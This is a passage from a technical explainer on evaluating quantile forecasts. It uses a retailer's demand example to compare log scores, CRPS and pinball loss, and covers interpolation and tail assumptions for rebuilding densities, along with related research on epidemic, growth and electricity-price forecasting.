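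Weaker assumptions give a range of log scores instead of a single value. Suppose the retailer assumes that the density never increases as demand rises above 100 units. The density at 125 is then at most the average density between 100 and 118, which is 0.0139. The same limit applies from 118 to 125, so those seven units contain at most 0.097 of the probability. At least 0.053 therefore lies in the 15 units from 125 to 140, so the density at 125 is at least 0.0035. The log score is between 4.28 and 5.65. If the retailer treats demand as a whole number and scores the probability of selling exactly 125 units, that probability is between 0 and 0.15, so the score can be anything from about 1.90 upwards.

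The exact CRPS also depends on how the probability is spread, but much less. Redistributing the 0.15 probability between 118 and 140 changes the CRPS by at most 1.7 units when demand is 125.

### Outcomes beyond the outermost quantile

Between two neighboring quantiles, an analyst can divide the interval's probability by its width to get an average density. Above 140, the retailer's forecast has a probability of 0.1 but no upper end, so there is no width to divide by. Even assuming the density never increases beyond 100 units, the log score for a demand of 160 could be anything from 5.30 to infinity.

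The two earlier forecasters had the same WIS when demand was 400, but different log scores. The one who spread the top tenth of probability evenly between 140 and 160 has an infinite log score, and the one who spread it evenly between 140 and 1,000 has a log score of 9.06.

Bracher and colleagues considered approximating the log score from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's 23 quantiles. They thought a pragmatic way to interpolate between the quantiles could be found, but saw no easily justifiable way to score outcomes outside the widest interval. Scoring these outcomes would require strong assumptions about the tails, and their scores usually have a large effect on the average log score.

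Such outcomes are also common. The widest interval has 98% coverage, so 2% of outcomes fall outside it even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Bracher and colleagues estimate that this happens about once a week with forecasts for more than 50 US states and territories. If a calibrated model outputs only the nine deciles, a fifth of outcomes fall outside the grid, or about ten a week for 50 states.

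The effect of the tail assumption shows up in an example from Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. They start from a log-normal forecast with a median of about 55 and take its 23 quantiles. They then build two other distributions with the same quantiles, one with normal tails and one with the much heavier tails of a Cauchy distribution. The distributions look almost the same on a plot, but their log scores diverge in the tails. The 0.99 quantile is 175, and for two outcomes well above it their construction gives these log scores:

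| Outcome | Normal tails | Original log-normal | Cauchy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 12.9 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| 500 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 |

The WIS is the same across each row. If one state in 50 has an outcome of 500, switching from normal to Cauchy tails lowers the average log score by 0.26. To get the same improvement, a model would need a density about 30% higher at the outcome in every state.

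Leaving out the outcomes beyond the grid would reward overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster puts her 0.1 quantile at 99 and her 0.9 quantile at 101, and the analyst assumes an even spread between them. Her log score is 0.92 whenever demand falls between 99 and 101, and the analyst drops the weeks when it doesn't. She would easily beat the retailer, although demand almost never falls within her interval.

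Bracher and colleagues point out that capping the score makes it improper. The FluSight Challenge, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's influenza forecasting contest, limited the penalty for any one forecast to 10. A forecaster who gives an outcome a probability below about 0.00005 would already receive the maximum penalty if it occurred, so she loses nothing by lowering that probability to zero and moving it to other outcomes.

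Adding more extreme levels, such as 0.001 and 0.999, would mean fewer outcomes fall outside the outermost quantiles, but some still would. Bracher and colleagues also doubt that forecasters would be comfortable stating such extreme quantiles.

### Scoring the probability of an interval

An analyst could avoid densities by scoring the probability of the interval that contains the outcome. If demand is 125, it falls in the interval from 118 to 140, which has a probability of 0.15, so the score is the negative logarithm of 0.15, or 1.90.

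The grid sets the probability of each interval in advance. A forecaster whose 0.75 and 0.9 quantiles are 20 and 10,000 also scores 1.90 when the outcome falls between them. With deciles, each of the ten intervals has probability 0.1, so every forecast scores 2.30 whatever the outcome.

On an uneven grid, the score rewards dishonest forecasts. The retailer's intervals have probabilities of 0.1, 0.15, 0.25, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1, so her expected score is 1.72 if her quantiles are correct. Suppose another forecaster states zero for the two lowest quantiles and one million for the other three. If the product always sells at least one unit but never a million, every outcome falls between this forecaster's 0.25 quantile and median. This useless forecast gets a better score of 1.39 every week, although its pinball loss at the median alone would be almost 500,000.

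The log score works for interval probabilities when someone fixes the intervals before the forecasters choose their probabilities. The FluSight Challenge did this by dividing the range of possible flu activity into bins and asking for the probability of each. A forecaster who gives more probability to the bin that occurs gets a better score, and the uncapped score is proper. Bracher and colleagues explain that this was impractical for COVID-19 because outcomes varied so much between places and over time that a sensible set of bins was hard to define, especially under time pressure.

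Converting a quantile forecast into such bins requires further assumptions. If one bin runs from 120 to 130 units, the retailer's forecast implies only that the bin's probability is between 0 and 0.15.

### The asymmetric Laplace likelihood

One well-known likelihood does seem to match quantile forecasts. Yu and Moyeed (2001), in *Bayesian quantile regression*, proposed using the asymmetric Laplace distribution, whose density has a sharp peak and falls off exponentially at a different rate on each side. For a forecast q at level τ, the density is

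f(y) = (τ(1 − τ)/σ) exp(−L(q, y)/σ)

where L is the pinball loss and σ is a scale parameter. The τ-quantile of this distribution is q. Taking the negative logarithm gives

−ln f(y) = L(q, y)/σ + ln σ − ln(τ(1 − τ))

With σ fixed at 1, this is the pinball loss plus a constant, so minimising the total pinball loss is the same as maximising this likelihood. That can make the pinball loss look like a log-likelihood.

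However, each level has its own asymmetric Laplace density, which always peaks at that level's quantile, so the retailer's five levels give five densities with peaks at 70, 85, 100, 118 and 140. With σ = 1, their log scores for an outcome of 125 are 7.91, 11.67, 13.89, 6.92 and 3.91, and there is no reason to call any one of them the log score of the forecast.

These densities also contradict the rest of the forecast. With σ = 1, the density for the median has an 80% interval of about 97 to 103, while the retailer's is 70 to 140. A larger σ widens the interval but keeps it symmetric about 100. If σ is chosen so that the density for level 0.9 has its median at 100, its 0.1 quantile is about −10 units instead of the forecast's 70.

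Multiplying the five densities together does not give a density, because the area under the product is not 1. The factor needed to make the area 1 depends on the gaps between the quantiles, so the negative log of the rescaled product would no longer match the pinball loss.

Yu, Dang and colleagues, who support the method, accept in *Comment on Article by Spokoiny, Wang and Härdle* that the true distribution in practical problems is almost never asymmetric Laplace, but they write that the likelihood works in practice. Their defence is about estimating quantiles, where it holds up well. *On posterior concentration rates for Bayesian quantile regression* (Sriram and Ramamoorthi, 2018) gives conditions under which the estimates still approach the true quantile at the usual rate, with errors that shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

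The estimates work because of the pinball loss. *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression* (2026) studies a modified likelihood whose τ-quantile is still in the right place but whose logarithm is no longer the pinball loss. It proves that, for any fixed settings of this likelihood, some smooth error distribution makes a wrong value fit better than the true quantile.

Yang, Wang and He (2016), in *Posterior Inference in Bayesian Quantile Regression with Asymmetric Laplace Likelihood*, show that this likelihood's Bayesian intervals for the quantile are not valid without a correction, even in large samples. The posterior variance is proportional to σ, so doubling σ doubles the variance even though the data and the estimate's actual error stay the same. Yang and colleagues derive a simple adjustment that removes this dependence on σ.

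The errors are larger when an analyst treats the asymmetric Laplace as the actual distribution of the data. Giri and Zheng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall under the Asymmetric Laplace Working Likelihood in Bayesian Quantile Regression*, fitted it at level 0.05 to ten years of daily returns on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The estimated quantile matched the historical value of −1.74%. The average return on days at or below that quantile was −2.81%, but it was −1.89% under the fitted distribution.

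In the asymmetric Laplace distribution, a single σ sets the rate of decay on both sides of the quantile. The best-fitting σ is the mean pinball loss. For SPY, 65% of that loss came from returns above the quantile, so the estimate of how bad the worst days are depended mostly on the other days. In simulations, Giri and Zheng's 95% intervals for the tail average contained the true value 95.9% of the time when the data were asymmetric Laplace, but never when the data were normal, Student-t or resampled from actual returns.

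Estimating σ adds no information about the forecasts either. With the best-fitting σ, the average log score at one level is the logarithm of the mean pinball loss plus a constant, so it ranks models at that level exactly as the mean pinball loss does.

### Choosing a family of distributions

The log score is well defined if the analyst assumes that the forecast belongs to a particular family of distributions. Perez-Diaz and colleagues prove that if the family has d parameters, quantiles at d or more well-chosen levels identify them at least locally, meaning that no other nearby parameter values give the same quantiles. Quantiles at any two levels determine the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution. A Student-t distribution needs at least three levels, including some in the tails, because quantiles near the median contain little information about how heavy the tails are.

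The score then depends on the choice of family. Suppose the retailer's analyst uses only the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, 70 and 140. A normal distribution with these quantiles has a mean of 105 and a standard deviation of 27.3. A symmetric Laplace distribution can match them too. If demand is 125, the log score is 4.49 for the normal and 4.69 for the Laplace. If demand is 250, the scores are 18.3 and 10.4. The retailer's forecast gives no reason to prefer either distribution.

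Another problem is that no normal distribution matches all five quantiles. The one that matches the median and the 0.9 quantile has a 0.1 quantile of 60, whereas the retailer forecast 70. This distribution has a log score of 4.68 for an outcome of 125, but that is not a score of the retailer's forecast.

A parametric forecast avoids these problems, because the family is part of the forecast and the log score measures how good that choice was.

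### Undefined or only costly to compute

The likelihood is undefined for a forecast on a finite grid of quantiles. People sometimes call an undefined likelihood intractable, but they also use that word for a likelihood that is only slow to compute or that depends on an analyst's assumptions.

A model of the whole quantile function does have a log-likelihood, because a smooth, increasing quantile function has exactly one density. *Joint Estimation of Quantile Planes over Arbitrary Predictor Spaces* (Yang and Tokdar, 2015) computes the density at an outcome by finding the level at which the quantile equals the outcome, then taking one over the slope of the quantile function at that level.

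In the shop with exponential waiting times, Q(p) = −10 ln(1 − p). If a customer arrives after ten minutes, we need the level p where Q(p) = 10. The median, 6.9 minutes, is too low and the 0.75 quantile, 13.9 minutes, is too high, so p is between 0.5 and 0.75. The midpoint, 0.625, gives 9.8 minutes, which is slightly too low. Halving the range repeatedly gives a level of about 0.632. The slope of Q there is 27.2, so the density is 1/27.2 = 0.037 and the log score is 3.30, which matches the direct formula.

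This search takes little compute. Yang and Tokdar's program took two seconds on a desktop processor to evaluate the likelihood 1,000 times for 1,000 observations with seven explanatory variables. The program also used a grid of levels, spaced 0.01 apart with extra levels in the tails, but only to approximate a function that the model defines at every level. A finer grid would therefore bring the result closer to the exact likelihood, whereas a forecast that consists only of the grid has no exact likelihood to approximate.

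*Tukey g-and-h neural network regression for non-Gaussian data* (2024) uses the same method with a neural network. The network outputs four parameters of a function that turns a normal random variable into a skewed or heavy-tailed one. The function has no simple inverse, but it is increasing, so a binary search like the one above finds the inverse. This lets the network learn by maximising the exact likelihood.

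Other networks take the quantile level as an input and learn by minimising the pinball loss over many levels. *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review, lists the lack of a closed-form density as their main drawback compared with normalizing flows, networks built so that their density is easy to compute. A density can still be defined without a formula, and an analyst can find it by the same search as long as the network's output increases smoothly with the level. If the output falls anywhere as the level rises, the quantiles cross and the method fails.

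An analyst can interpolate between a finite set of quantiles, which makes the log score easy to compute, but the score then depends on the interpolation method. Feng, Chen and He (2015), in *Bayesian quantile regression with approximate likelihood*, note that several quantiles alone do not provide a likelihood. Their ideal solution is to average the density at the outcome over all distributions that match the quantiles, weighting each by its plausibility.

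The log score depends heavily on the weights. If the retailer considers only the three densities in the first table and weights them equally, the average density at 125 is 0.0256 and the log score is 3.66. If she gives the even spread a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the log score is 4.64.

Feng and colleagues found this averaging computationally infeasible for more than one quantile, so they instead spread the probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles and used half of a normal distribution for each tail, with a width the analyst sets in advance. They prove that the resulting inferences approach those from the ideal method as the number of quantile levels grows and the gaps between them shrink. The proof assumes that the densities are bounded, do not change too quickly and have thin enough tails.

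That result supports interpolation on a dense grid of levels, but it gives no guarantee for only five or nine quantiles. Anyone who publishes a log score from an interpolated grid should therefore state the interpolation rule and the tail assumption.

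## Obtaining a density from a quantile model

The retailer can compute a pinball loss and choose a stock level from the five quantiles alone. Other tasks need a full distribution. A contest may rank forecasts by log score, which requires a density at the outcome. The retailer may want the probability that demand exceeds 110 or 200 units, neither of which is one of her quantile values. She may want to simulate thousands of weeks to test a stocking rule, which requires random draws. If none of these applies, rebuilding a density only adds assumptions.

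To rebuild the distribution, an analyst can sort any crossed quantiles, interpolate between adjacent ones, choose a distribution for each tail and check the result. She can also fit one family of distributions to all the quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues describe both approaches. Either one gives a distribution for a single period, so simulating several weeks also requires a model of how the weeks depend on each other.

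### Interpolating between the quantiles

The simplest method is to join the known points of the distribution function with straight lines. Between 118 and 140 units, the function rises by 0.15 over 22 units, so the density is 0.15/22 = 0.0068 per unit. The density is 0.0100 from 70 to 85, 0.0167 from 85 to 100 and 0.0139 from 100 to 118. The probability that demand exceeds 110 is then 0.25 + 0.25 × 8/18 = 0.36. Joining the points of the quantile function gives the same lines with the axes swapped, and so the same density.

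This step density jumps at every quantile. It makes a demand of 117 twice as likely as a demand of 119, although the forecast contains no evidence of such a sharp change.

A monotone cubic spline removes the jumps. It joins the points with cubic curves whose slopes match where they meet, so the density, which is the slope of the distribution function, is continuous. The spline must be monotone, meaning that it never falls, because a falling distribution function would imply negative probabilities. The analyst still has to choose the slope at each quantile. One common rule takes the average of the two neighbouring steps, which gives 0.0104 at 118, and reduces it if the curve would otherwise fall.

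A fitted family gives a smooth density for the middle and the tails together. For example, the lognormal distribution (the distribution of a variable whose logarithm is normal) that best fits the retailer's forecast on the logarithmic scale has quantiles of 71.0, 83.4, 99.7, 119.1 and 139.9, close to the stated 70, 85, 100, 118 and 140. Here are the log scores for the three methods, using the averaging rule for the spline.

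| Demand | Step density | Monotone spline | Fitted lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 4.28 | 4.51 | 4.54 |
| 119 | 4.99 | 4.63 | 4.59 |
| 125 | 4.99 | 4.97 | 4.78 |

The largest gap in any row is 0.4. The quantiles alone are consistent with any log score, but all three methods assume that the density changes gradually or stays flat between quantiles.

Interpolation carries any noise in the estimated quantiles into the density. If the model had estimated the 0.25 quantile as 80 instead of 85, the first three steps would be 0.0150, 0.0125 and 0.0139, and the density would have two peaks instead of one. A fitted lognormal always has a single peak, so it would remove this false second peak, but it would also remove a real one.

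An analyst who fits a family can also give more weight to the more reliable quantiles. Perez-Diaz and colleagues suggest weights proportional to f²/(τ(1 − τ)), where f is the fitted density at the quantile of level τ. Up to a constant, this is the inverse of the large-sample variance of an estimated quantile. For a normal distribution, the 0.9 quantile gets about 54% of the median's weight. The weights depend on the fit, so the analyst starts with equal weights, fits the family, updates the weights and fits again.

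### Adding the tails

*distfromq* (Ray and Gerding, 2024) is an R package that builds a distribution from a list of quantiles. It has functions to evaluate the distribution's density, cumulative distribution function and quantile function, and to draw random samples from it.

Between the outermost quantiles, the package fits a monotone cubic spline. Random draws need the quantile function, but inverting the spline directly to get it can be numerically unstable, according to the *distfromq* vignette (user guide). The package therefore evaluates the spline at a grid of extra points between each pair of quantiles and joins them with straight lines. The density is again a step function, but with much narrower steps. With 20 extra points between 118 and 140, each step is about one unit wide.

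For the tails, the package assumes a location-scale family, in which every member has the form Y = a + bZ for a fixed distribution Z. The default is the normal family, according to the documentation of the package's density function, *make_d_fn* (2024). Two quantiles are enough to find a and b, and the package uses the two outermost ones on each side. For the retailer's upper tail,

b = (140 − 118) / (z(0.9) − z(0.75))

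a = 140 − b × z(0.9)

where z(τ) is the quantile of Z at level τ. For the normal family, z(0.75) is 0.674 and z(0.9) is 1.282, so b is 36.2 and a is 93.6. The package uses this normal distribution only above 140, where it contains exactly the missing probability of 0.1. The value of 93.6 is therefore not an estimate of average demand.

For a lognormal tail, applying the same formulas to the logarithms of the quantiles gives a = 4.581 and b = 0.282. For the heavy-tailed Cauchy family, z(0.75) = 1 and z(0.9) = 3.078, so a = 107.4 and b = 10.6.

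Suppose demand turns out to be 400 units. The log scores are

- normal: ½ × 8.456² + ln 36.24 + 0.919 = 40.3
- lognormal: ½ × 5.009² + ln 0.2816 + ln 400 + 0.919 = 18.2
- Cauchy: ln(π × 10.59 × (1 + 27.63²)) = 10.1

In each formula, the squared number is the distance between 400 and a in units of b (on the logarithmic scale for the lognormal). The constant 0.919 is ½ ln 2π. All three distributions have the same five quantiles, so they have the same WIS of 282.9.

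| | Normal tail | Lognormal tail | Cauchy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score if demand is 160 | 6.19 | 6.27 | 6.75 |
| Log score if demand is 200 | 8.82 | 8.20 | 7.85 |
| Log score if demand is 400 | 40.3 | 18.2 | 10.1 |
| Probability of demand above 200 | 0.0017 | 0.0054 | 0.036 |
| Probability of demand above 400 | about 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.0000003 | 0.012 |

The Cauchy tail has the worst score at 160 and the best at 400, because a heavy tail puts more probability far above 140 and so leaves less just above it.

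The last row is the easiest to compare with experience. The retailer should see demand above 400 about once every 87 weeks under the Cauchy tail and about once every 70,000 years under the lognormal tail. If she has sold the product for ten years and never sold more than 250 units in a week, the Cauchy tail is implausible.

The tails also affect the mean. With the step density in the middle, mean demand is 102.9 units for normal tails and 103.5 for lognormal tails. For Cauchy tails the mean is undefined because its integral does not converge. Cauchy tails are therefore unsuitable for a retailer who needs an average.

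Random draws also depend on the tails. The package picks a number uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and returns the quantile at that level. A level of 0.95 gives a demand of 153 with the normal tail, 155 with the lognormal tail and 174 with the Cauchy tail.

The lower tail can extend to impossible values. When the two lowest quantiles are 70 and 85, the normal tail gives negative demand a probability of 0.00002, but the Cauchy tail gives it 0.025. The lognormal tail gives it zero, which is a good reason to use that tail for quantities that cannot be negative.

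The package uses the same family for both tails, but an analyst working by hand could choose others. An exponential tail through 118 and 140, for example, gives a log score of 16.3 at 400. Perez-Diaz and colleagues mention the generalised Pareto distribution, which statisticians often use for values above a high threshold. Its extra parameter, for the heaviness of the tail, could be estimated from past data but not from the two outermost quantiles.

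### Repeated values and point masses

Some forecasts give the same value at several levels. For the product that sells nothing in three weeks out of ten, the quantiles at levels 0.1 and 0.25 are both zero. *distfromq* interprets a repeated value as a point mass, a single value with positive probability. The mass is the difference between the highest and lowest levels that share the value, which is 0.15 here. With normal tails, another 0.1 of the probability would lie below zero. With lognormal tails, the package instead puts all the probability up to the highest zero quantile at zero, so the mass is 0.25. The true probability of zero sales is 0.3, but these quantiles imply only that it is at least 0.25.

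The package then removes the point masses, rescales the remaining probability, and fits the spline and tails to what is left. It can still compute the distribution function, quantiles and random draws. It returns an error if the user asks for a density, because the distribution function has no slope where it jumps.

An analyst might try to avoid the error by moving the repeated values slightly apart, but this can make the log score arbitrarily good. Suppose pooling has repaired a crossed forecast by setting both the 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles to 109. Moving them to 108.9995 and 109.0005 puts a probability of 0.25 in a gap of 0.001 units. The density there is 250, so the log score is −5.5 if demand is 109. With a gap of a millionth of a unit, the log score is −12.4, and it falls without limit as the gap shrinks.

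Demand comes in whole units, so an outcome of exactly 109 is quite possible. The spike would then lower the step density's score for that week from about 4.3 to −12.4. That one week would lower the average over a year by about 0.32, which could easily decide a comparison between models. A forecaster could also put a narrow spike on every whole number.

For whole-number outcomes, the solution is to score a probability instead of a density. The probability of selling 109 units is the probability the rebuilt distribution assigns to the range from 108.5 to 109.5. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this score cannot fall below zero. For the retailer's original forecast and a demand of 125, the step density gives a probability of 0.0068, so the score is 4.99, as before.

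### Checking the result

The first check is whether the rebuilt distribution keeps the model's predicted quantiles. Interpolation does so by construction, but a fitted family usually doesn't. The fitted lognormal gives a probability of 0.274 at or below 85 units, compared with 0.25 in the retailer's model. Whether this difference matters depends on the decision, but the analyst is no longer scoring exactly the model's forecast.

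The analyst should also plot the density. Extra peaks, long flat stretches or probability on impossible values usually come from noisy quantiles or an unsuitable tail.

Then she should count the outcomes beyond the outermost quantiles and recompute the scores with a second tail family. If the ranking of the models changes, the comparison depends on the assumed tails. Choosing the tail that scores best on the test data makes the model look better than it is, so she should choose it using earlier data or before seeing any outcomes.

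### Evidence from epidemics, growth and electricity prices

Ray and colleagues built their normal-tailed and Cauchy-tailed versions of a log-normal forecast with the same method that *distfromq* uses. They concluded that a spline approximates the density reasonably well within the range of the quantiles, and that extrapolating beyond it is harder. Their example had 23 levels, and the vignette repeats it with nine deciles. Applying the tail formulas to both grids shows how much a wider grid helps.

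| Tail family | 0.99 quantile, extrapolated from nine deciles | 0.999 quantile, extrapolated from 23 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 152 | 236 |
| Lognormal (the true family) | 175 | 256 |
| Cauchy | 449 | 613 |

With 23 levels, the forecast includes the 0.99 quantile, so nobody has to extrapolate it. Different extrapolations then disagree only at more extreme levels, which fewer outcomes reach.

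*Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016), a staff report that the *American Economic Review* published in 2019, uses quantile regression to forecast the growth of US gross domestic product from current growth and an index of financial conditions. To obtain a density for each quarter, they fitted a skewed-t distribution to the predicted quantiles at 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95. This distribution has four parameters, which control location, scale, skewness and the heaviness of the tails. They found that the lower quantiles of growth fall when financial conditions tighten, while the upper ones barely move. In recessions, the fitted distributions have a long left tail.

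In *Constructing density forecasts from quantile regressions*, Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2024) argue that the skewed-t distribution can hide multiple peaks. They instead sort the quantiles, join the points of the distribution function with straight lines, and add normal tails through the two outermost quantiles on each side. They usually used 19 quantile levels, from 0.05 to 0.95.

They first tested both methods on simulated data with known distributions. The table shows the average gap between the log scores of the fitted and true densities, for samples of 100 observations.

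| True distribution | Interpolated quantiles | Fitted skewed-t |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Skewed | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Skewed with heavy tails | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Two peaks | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Three peaks | 0.05 | 0.26 |

With 1,000 observations, the gap for interpolation fell to 0.03 or less in every case. The skewed-t fit did not improve noticeably for distributions with several peaks, because a skewed-t density has only one peak, however much data is used to fit it.

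Interpolation was markedly less accurate with only four quantile levels. It was also less accurate with 99 levels, especially in small samples, because the most extreme quantiles were noisy. These results suggest caution about interpolating the retailer's five levels.

In the growth data, Mitchell and colleagues found several peaks in the forecasts for 2008, during the financial crisis, where the skewed-t fit showed only a long left tail. Noisy quantiles can create false peaks, but in their simulations that risk fell quickly to zero for samples of more than 50 observations, and the growth data had more than that. The peaks were weaker in forecasts that used only data available at the time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that better predictors might shift the whole distribution in a recession instead of changing its shape.

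The peaks made little difference to average accuracy. For one-quarter-ahead forecasts from 1993 to 2015, the interpolated densities had a CRPS 1–2% lower than the skewed-t densities. Their log score was 0.01 better or 0.23 worse, depending on how the regressions were estimated, and the financial crisis dominated these averages. None of the differences was statistically significant. Both methods also gave very similar estimates of average growth in the worst 5% of cases. Either method is therefore suitable for estimating that average, but a family with a single peak cannot show whether two distinct outcomes are likely.

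Mitchell and colleagues also replaced the normal tails with two other families and found that the densities looked and forecast much the same. This is consistent with the retailer's example, because their outermost levels were 0.05 and 0.95, whereas hers are 0.1 and 0.9, and an outcome of 400 is 260 units above her highest quantile, almost 12 times the gap between her two highest quantiles. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the tail has to be chosen separately for each application.

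Interpolation can also supply quantiles that a model does not output. *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (Lipiecki and Weron, 2026) evaluates Chronos-2, which outputs 21 quantile levels: 0.01, 0.99, and every 0.05 from 0.05 to 0.95. Interpolating between them gives all 99 percentiles without any assumption about the tails, because the model already outputs the 1st and 99th. These percentiles are enough to approximate the CRPS, but not to compute a log score when a price falls below the 1st or above the 99th.

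The interpolation is least accurate where the levels are far apart. For a standard normal distribution, a straight line between the 0.95 and 0.99 quantiles gives 1.99 at level 0.97, while the true quantile is 1.88.

Moirai-2 outputs only nine deciles, but it can produce more by feeding them back into the model, generating further sets of deciles and sampling from those. TimesFM-2.5 also outputs nine deciles. In Lipiecki and Weron's simulated battery trading, one strategy set its price limits at the 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles and another at 0.1 and 0.9. With TimesFM-2.5, both strategies earned exactly €98,639 in Germany, which suggests that its 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles were used in place of the missing 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles. Each of the other models earned between about €8,600 and €15,200 more with the wider limits, so TimesFM-2.5 probably lost some profit by lacking those levels.

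### Models of the whole quantile function

Some models output a quantile function Q that covers every level between 0 and 1, so no interpolation is needed. If Q is smooth and increasing, the forecast has its own density and log score, as with the shop's waiting times. But at levels where the model saw little data, the shape of Q still comes from an assumption, which is built into the model.

**Splines.** In 2019, Gasthaus and colleagues proposed a neural network that outputs a quantile function made of straight segments. The network outputs the starting value, the levels at which the segments meet and the slope of each segment. The slopes are nonnegative, so the quantiles cannot cross. Training minimises the CRPS, which has an exact formula for this kind of function.

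The density is one over the slope of the segment that contains the outcome. A segment that rises from 118 to 140 between levels 0.75 and 0.9 has a slope of 146.7, so the density is 0.0068, the same as in the step density. The top segment has to end at a finite value at level 1. If it ends at 190, the model gives no probability to demand above 190, and an outcome of 400 has an infinite log score.

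**Implicit quantile networks** take the quantile level as an input and learn from levels drawn at random between 0 and 1. An analyst can find the density with the same search used for the shop's waiting times, but only if the output increases with the level, which an ordinary network does not guarantee.

The network also learns little about extreme levels, because only about one draw in 100 is above 0.99 and the pinball loss there is small. For a correct normal forecast, levels above 0.99 contribute 0.05% of the expected CRPS. A network can therefore be badly wrong above 0.99 and still have an excellent training score.

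**Bernstein polynomials.** This approach writes the quantile function as a weighted average of a few coefficients, with weights that depend on the level p. With three coefficients of 50, 95 and 165, for example,

Q(p) = 50(1 − p)² + 2 × 95p(1 − p) + 165p²

If the coefficients are in increasing order, Q increases everywhere, so a model only has to output ordered coefficients. The slope has a simple formula, which in this example is Q′(p) = 90(1 − p) + 140p. At the median, 101.25, the slope is 115, so the density is 1/115 ≈ 0.0087. The smallest and largest coefficients are the smallest and largest possible outcomes, so this model gives no probability to demand above 165. The data constrain that upper limit only weakly because few outcomes come near it.

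**Autoregressive quantile flows.** In 2022, Si, Kuleshov and Bishop described a method for forecasting several quantities at once, such as demand in successive weeks. The model has a quantile function for the first week, another for the second week given the first, and so on. To simulate a path, it draws a random quantile level for each week and uses each simulated demand as an input for the next. The density of the whole path is the product of the conditional densities, so the log score for two weeks is the sum of the two conditional log scores.

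Maximum likelihood, the usual training method for normalizing flows, requires the slope of each transformation. Si, Kuleshov and Bishop instead train with a score based on the CRPS, which avoids that calculation. But as with implicit quantile networks, this score puts little weight on extreme levels. Errors in the tails can also compound, because an unrealistic value for the first week becomes an input to the forecast for the second.

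In all four approaches, a developer can replace the outermost part of the quantile function with an explicit tail, such as an exponential or generalised Pareto distribution. This prevents infinite log scores for large outcomes and lets users test the tail assumption against past extremes.

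## Comparing a quantile model with a density model

Suppose the retailer can choose between two forecasts of next week's demand. Her quantile model returns the five quantiles, and a density model returns a normal distribution with mean 102 and standard deviation 27. Only the density model has a log score, so for a fair comparison she can take its quantiles at the same five levels and score both lists with the pinball loss.

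### Reducing both models to one grid

The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose the quantile levels that both models can supply.
2. Compute the density model's quantiles at those levels.
3. Sort the quantile model's values if any of them cross.
4. Compute both models' pinball losses on the same outcomes, with the same weights, divisor, scaling and order of averaging.
5. Report the density model's log score separately, and compare it only with the log scores of other density models.

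The quantile of the normal distribution at level τ is 102 + 27z(τ), where z(τ) is the standard normal quantile. At level 0.9 this is 102 + 27 × 1.282 = 136.6. If demand is 125, the two models have these losses.

| Level | Quantile model | Loss | Density model | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 5.50 | 67.4 | 5.76 |
| 0.25 | 85 | 10.00 | 83.8 | 10.30 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 12.50 | 102.0 | 11.50 |
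| 0.75 | 118 | 5.25 | 120.2 | 3.59 |
| 0.9 | 140 | 1.50 | 136.6 | 1.16 |
| Mean | | 6.95 | | 6.46 |

The density model did better this week, although one week is far too little evidence to choose a model. Its log score is 4.58, and a rival density model with mean 95 and standard deviation 30 scores 4.82. The retailer can rank these two models by log score but can't include the quantile model in that ranking.

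Reducing a density model to quantiles needs no assumption because a distribution determines all its quantiles. Some distributions, such as mixtures, have no formula for their quantiles, but a computer can search for the value at which the distribution function reaches 0.9. Turning quantiles into a density needs an assumption because the analyst has to pick one of the many densities that share the five quantiles. A log score then partly measures her choice.

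Reducing the density model to its quantiles is also fair to it. If its distribution is right, its 0.9 quantile has the lowest expected pinball loss at level 0.9.

Training can still give the quantile model a small advantage, because it is usually trained to minimise the pinball loss at these levels, while a density model is often trained to maximise the likelihood. If the density model's family doesn't fit the data, likelihood training can leave its quantiles slightly off. The effect may be minor, since Schulz and Lerch (2021), in *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, got similar results when they fitted a truncated logistic distribution by minimising the CRPS and by maximising the likelihood.

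### Unfair comparisons

Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and both models forecast it perfectly. A fair comparison would score them equally, but several common scoring methods do not. The table shows the expected scores.

| Scoring method | Quantile model | Density model | Apparent winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine deciles for both | 0.617 | 0.617 | Tie |
| Nine deciles against exact CRPS | 0.617 | 0.564 | Density model, by 9% |
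| Decile sum divided by ten against exact CRPS | 0.556 | 0.564 | Quantile model, by 1.5% |
| 21 levels against nine deciles | 0.540 | 0.617 | Quantile model, by 12% |
| Nine deciles against deciles from 20 random draws | 0.617 | about 0.645 | Quantile model, by 4–5% |
| Log score with assumed Cauchy tails against the true density | 1.50 | 1.42 | Density model, by 0.08 |

The 9% gap between the decile average and the exact CRPS is large enough to hide a serious fault. A density model whose distribution is 1.7 times too wide has an exact CRPS of 0.615, which would narrowly beat the perfect quantile model's decile average of 0.617.

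When two models are scored on different sets of quantile levels, the one with more levels near 0 and 1 usually gets the lower average pinball loss. The 21 levels in the table are those of Chronos-2. Haugland and colleagues avoided this problem by requesting only the nine deciles from Chronos-2, because the two models they compared it with, TiRex-2 and TimesFM-3, output only those.

Estimating quantiles from a few random draws adds noise, which raises the expected pinball loss. With 100 draws instead of 20, the increase falls below 1%, and with 1,000 it is about 0.1%. The noise also raises the expected CRPS, even when the CRPS of the draws is computed exactly. For a perfect forecast, the expected CRPS is 5% higher with 20 draws than with the full distribution. An analyst who has the density should therefore compute its quantiles directly or take thousands of draws. But if users only receive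 20 simulated outcomes, the noise is part of the forecast and should be included in the score.

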